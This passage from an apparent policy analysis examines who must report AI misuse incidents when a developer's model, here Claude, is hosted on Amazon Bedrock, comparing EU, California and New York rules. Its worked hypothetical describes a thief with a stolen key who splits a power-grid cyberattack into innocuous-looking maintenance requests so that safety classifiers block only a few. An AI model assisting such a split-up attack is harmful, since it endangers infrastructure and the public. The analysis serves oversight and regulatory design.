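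The Code is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines isn't in itself an offence. But the duty to report without undue delay is binding, and the Commission would probably use the Code's deadlines to judge a company that signed it. The Commission might find it harder to fault Anthropic for a late report if Amazon had known about the attack but Anthropic hadn't.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) also puts the duty on the developer. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A cloud company has no duty under these provisions for a model that it only hosts.

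SB 53 covers much less misuse than the European rules. An attack is generally covered only if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

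Suppose a criminal uses Claude to plan a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in property damage. If the criminal approved every step, Anthropic probably wouldn't have to report the attack, because a person supervised the model throughout. If the criminal instead gave an AI agent a target and left it unsupervised for a weekend, and it caused the same damage, Anthropic might have to report it. The prompts would show how often the criminal intervened, but on Bedrock, Anthropic would need to get that information from Amazon or the customer.

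The high threshold keeps the state from receiving thousands of reports of minor incidents. But the requirement about human oversight is harder to justify for cyberattacks, because the victims' losses don't depend on how often the attacker gave instructions.

Amazon could file a report voluntarily, because SB 53 accepts reports from members of the public. The state can share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public can't obtain the reports through California's public records law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so it doesn't cover lawful military uses of Claude.

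New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it focuses on the model's developer rather than the company that hosts it.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers of cloud infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department doesn't appear to have adopted a final rule.

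The proposal covered computing services on which customers can run software they choose. Someone who only sends prompts to Claude doesn't do that, so Bedrock might have fallen outside the rule. But customers can also use an AWS account to rent ordinary servers, so Amazon would probably have had to verify the Dutch insurer's identity anyway.

Such a rule would have had the same strengths and limits against proxy resellers and thieves as other identity checks. It also wouldn't have required Amazon to tell Anthropic about misuse.

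The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote use. It would let the Commerce Department require a licence before a foreign customer uses a controlled item through a cloud. The bill concerns who gets access, so it wouldn't settle who has to report an attack.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The government is due to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027.

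Google is the only one of the three large cloud sellers on that list, so the December deadline doesn't appear to apply to Amazon or Microsoft. Either may have made other commitments to the government. The commitments are voluntary even for the six companies on the list.

This leaves a gap in the audits. Anthropic's auditor could ask how the company learns about attacks through Bedrock and whether it acts on what it learns, but would need Amazon's cooperation to check how many attacks Anthropic never heard about. Google's auditor might be able to examine both Google's models and its cloud, depending on how broadly Google defines the audit.

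### A cyberattack through the insurer's account

Suppose a thief copies the insurer's Bedrock key and uses Claude Fable 5.2 to attack a Dutch electricity network. The thief splits the work into requests that look like routine maintenance, so the real-time classifiers block only a few. The attack destroys control equipment and leaves a city without power for several days.

| Day | What happens | Who must act |
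|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thief sends the first prompts, and Amazon stores them | Nobody has noticed yet |
| 4 | Amazon's automated search flags the account, and Amazon emails the insurer | The insurer must answer Amazon or risk suspension |
| 5 | The attack cuts the city's power | The network operator must warn the national authorities |
| 6 | The insurer reads the email and disables the key | The insurer must promptly tell Anthropic about the theft |
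| 14 | Investigators trace the attack to Claude and inform Anthropic | Anthropic's two-day deadline starts |
| 16 | Anthropic's first report to the AI Office is due | Anthropic |

Amazon is the first to see signs of misuse, on day 4. Its published terms and the AI Act don't clearly require it to tell Anthropic, though the two companies' private contract might. The network operator is the first to notice the blackout but can't tell that the attacker used Claude. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, such an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

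The insurer's notice on day 6 is the first message Anthropic is contractually entitled to receive. The insurer knows someone stole its key but may not know what the thief did, so Anthropic could learn about the theft with no reason to connect it to the blackout. Anthropic could ask the insurer for logs, if the insurer had kept any.

An Amazon reviewer could open the flagged prompts on day 6, recognise the electricity company from the news and suspend the account. If Amazon told Anthropic that day, Anthropic's report would be due on day 8 instead of day 16. The AI Office would have eight more days to warn other network operators about the technique.

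Amazon would only need to tell Anthropic which model the thief used, when the attack took place and what kind of target it hit. Anthropic could report a reasonable suspicion from that and add details in later updates.

The European deadline also depends on how bad the blackout was. If the operator had restored power within an hour, the disruption probably wouldn't have been irreversible. Anthropic might then have had five days, until day 19, to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It could learn the extent of the damage from the operator or the news, but only Amazon and perhaps the insurer could show it how much Claude had contributed.

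Under California's law, Anthropic probably wouldn't have to report this attack. If the blackout had seriously injured more than 50 people and Claude had run the attack without meaningful human oversight, the report would be due on day 29, 15 days after Anthropic discovered the incident. If people were still in danger when Anthropic found out, it would have only 24 hours to report. Amazon's stored prompts would again show whether a person had directed the attack.

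The evidence might be deleted before the final European report is due. Suppose Anthropic and the authorities resolve the incident on day 20. The final report is then due by day 80, and the Code requires the provider to describe the chain of events and the root cause. Amazon normally deletes text from Fable after at most 30 days, so the thief's first prompts would be gone by day 31, seven weeks before the report was due. Amazon could keep them longer if the law required it, but someone would have to ask before they were deleted.

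The choice of model would change how much evidence there was. With Opus 4.8, Amazon would have stored none of the prompts, so the investigation would depend on the insurer's logs. With one of Amazon's Nova models, Amazon would be both the company that saw the misuse and the provider responsible for reporting it, so it couldn't explain a delay by saying that another company had the facts.

Anthropic could reduce the delay for Claude by requiring Amazon to report serious attacks promptly as a condition of hosting the model. Amazon already accepts human review as a condition of access to some models, so this would be a modest addition. The companies may already have a similar agreement, but the AI Office can't assume so from their published terms. The Office could ask Anthropic to show how quickly a warning from Bedrock would reach the people who write Anthropic's incident reports.
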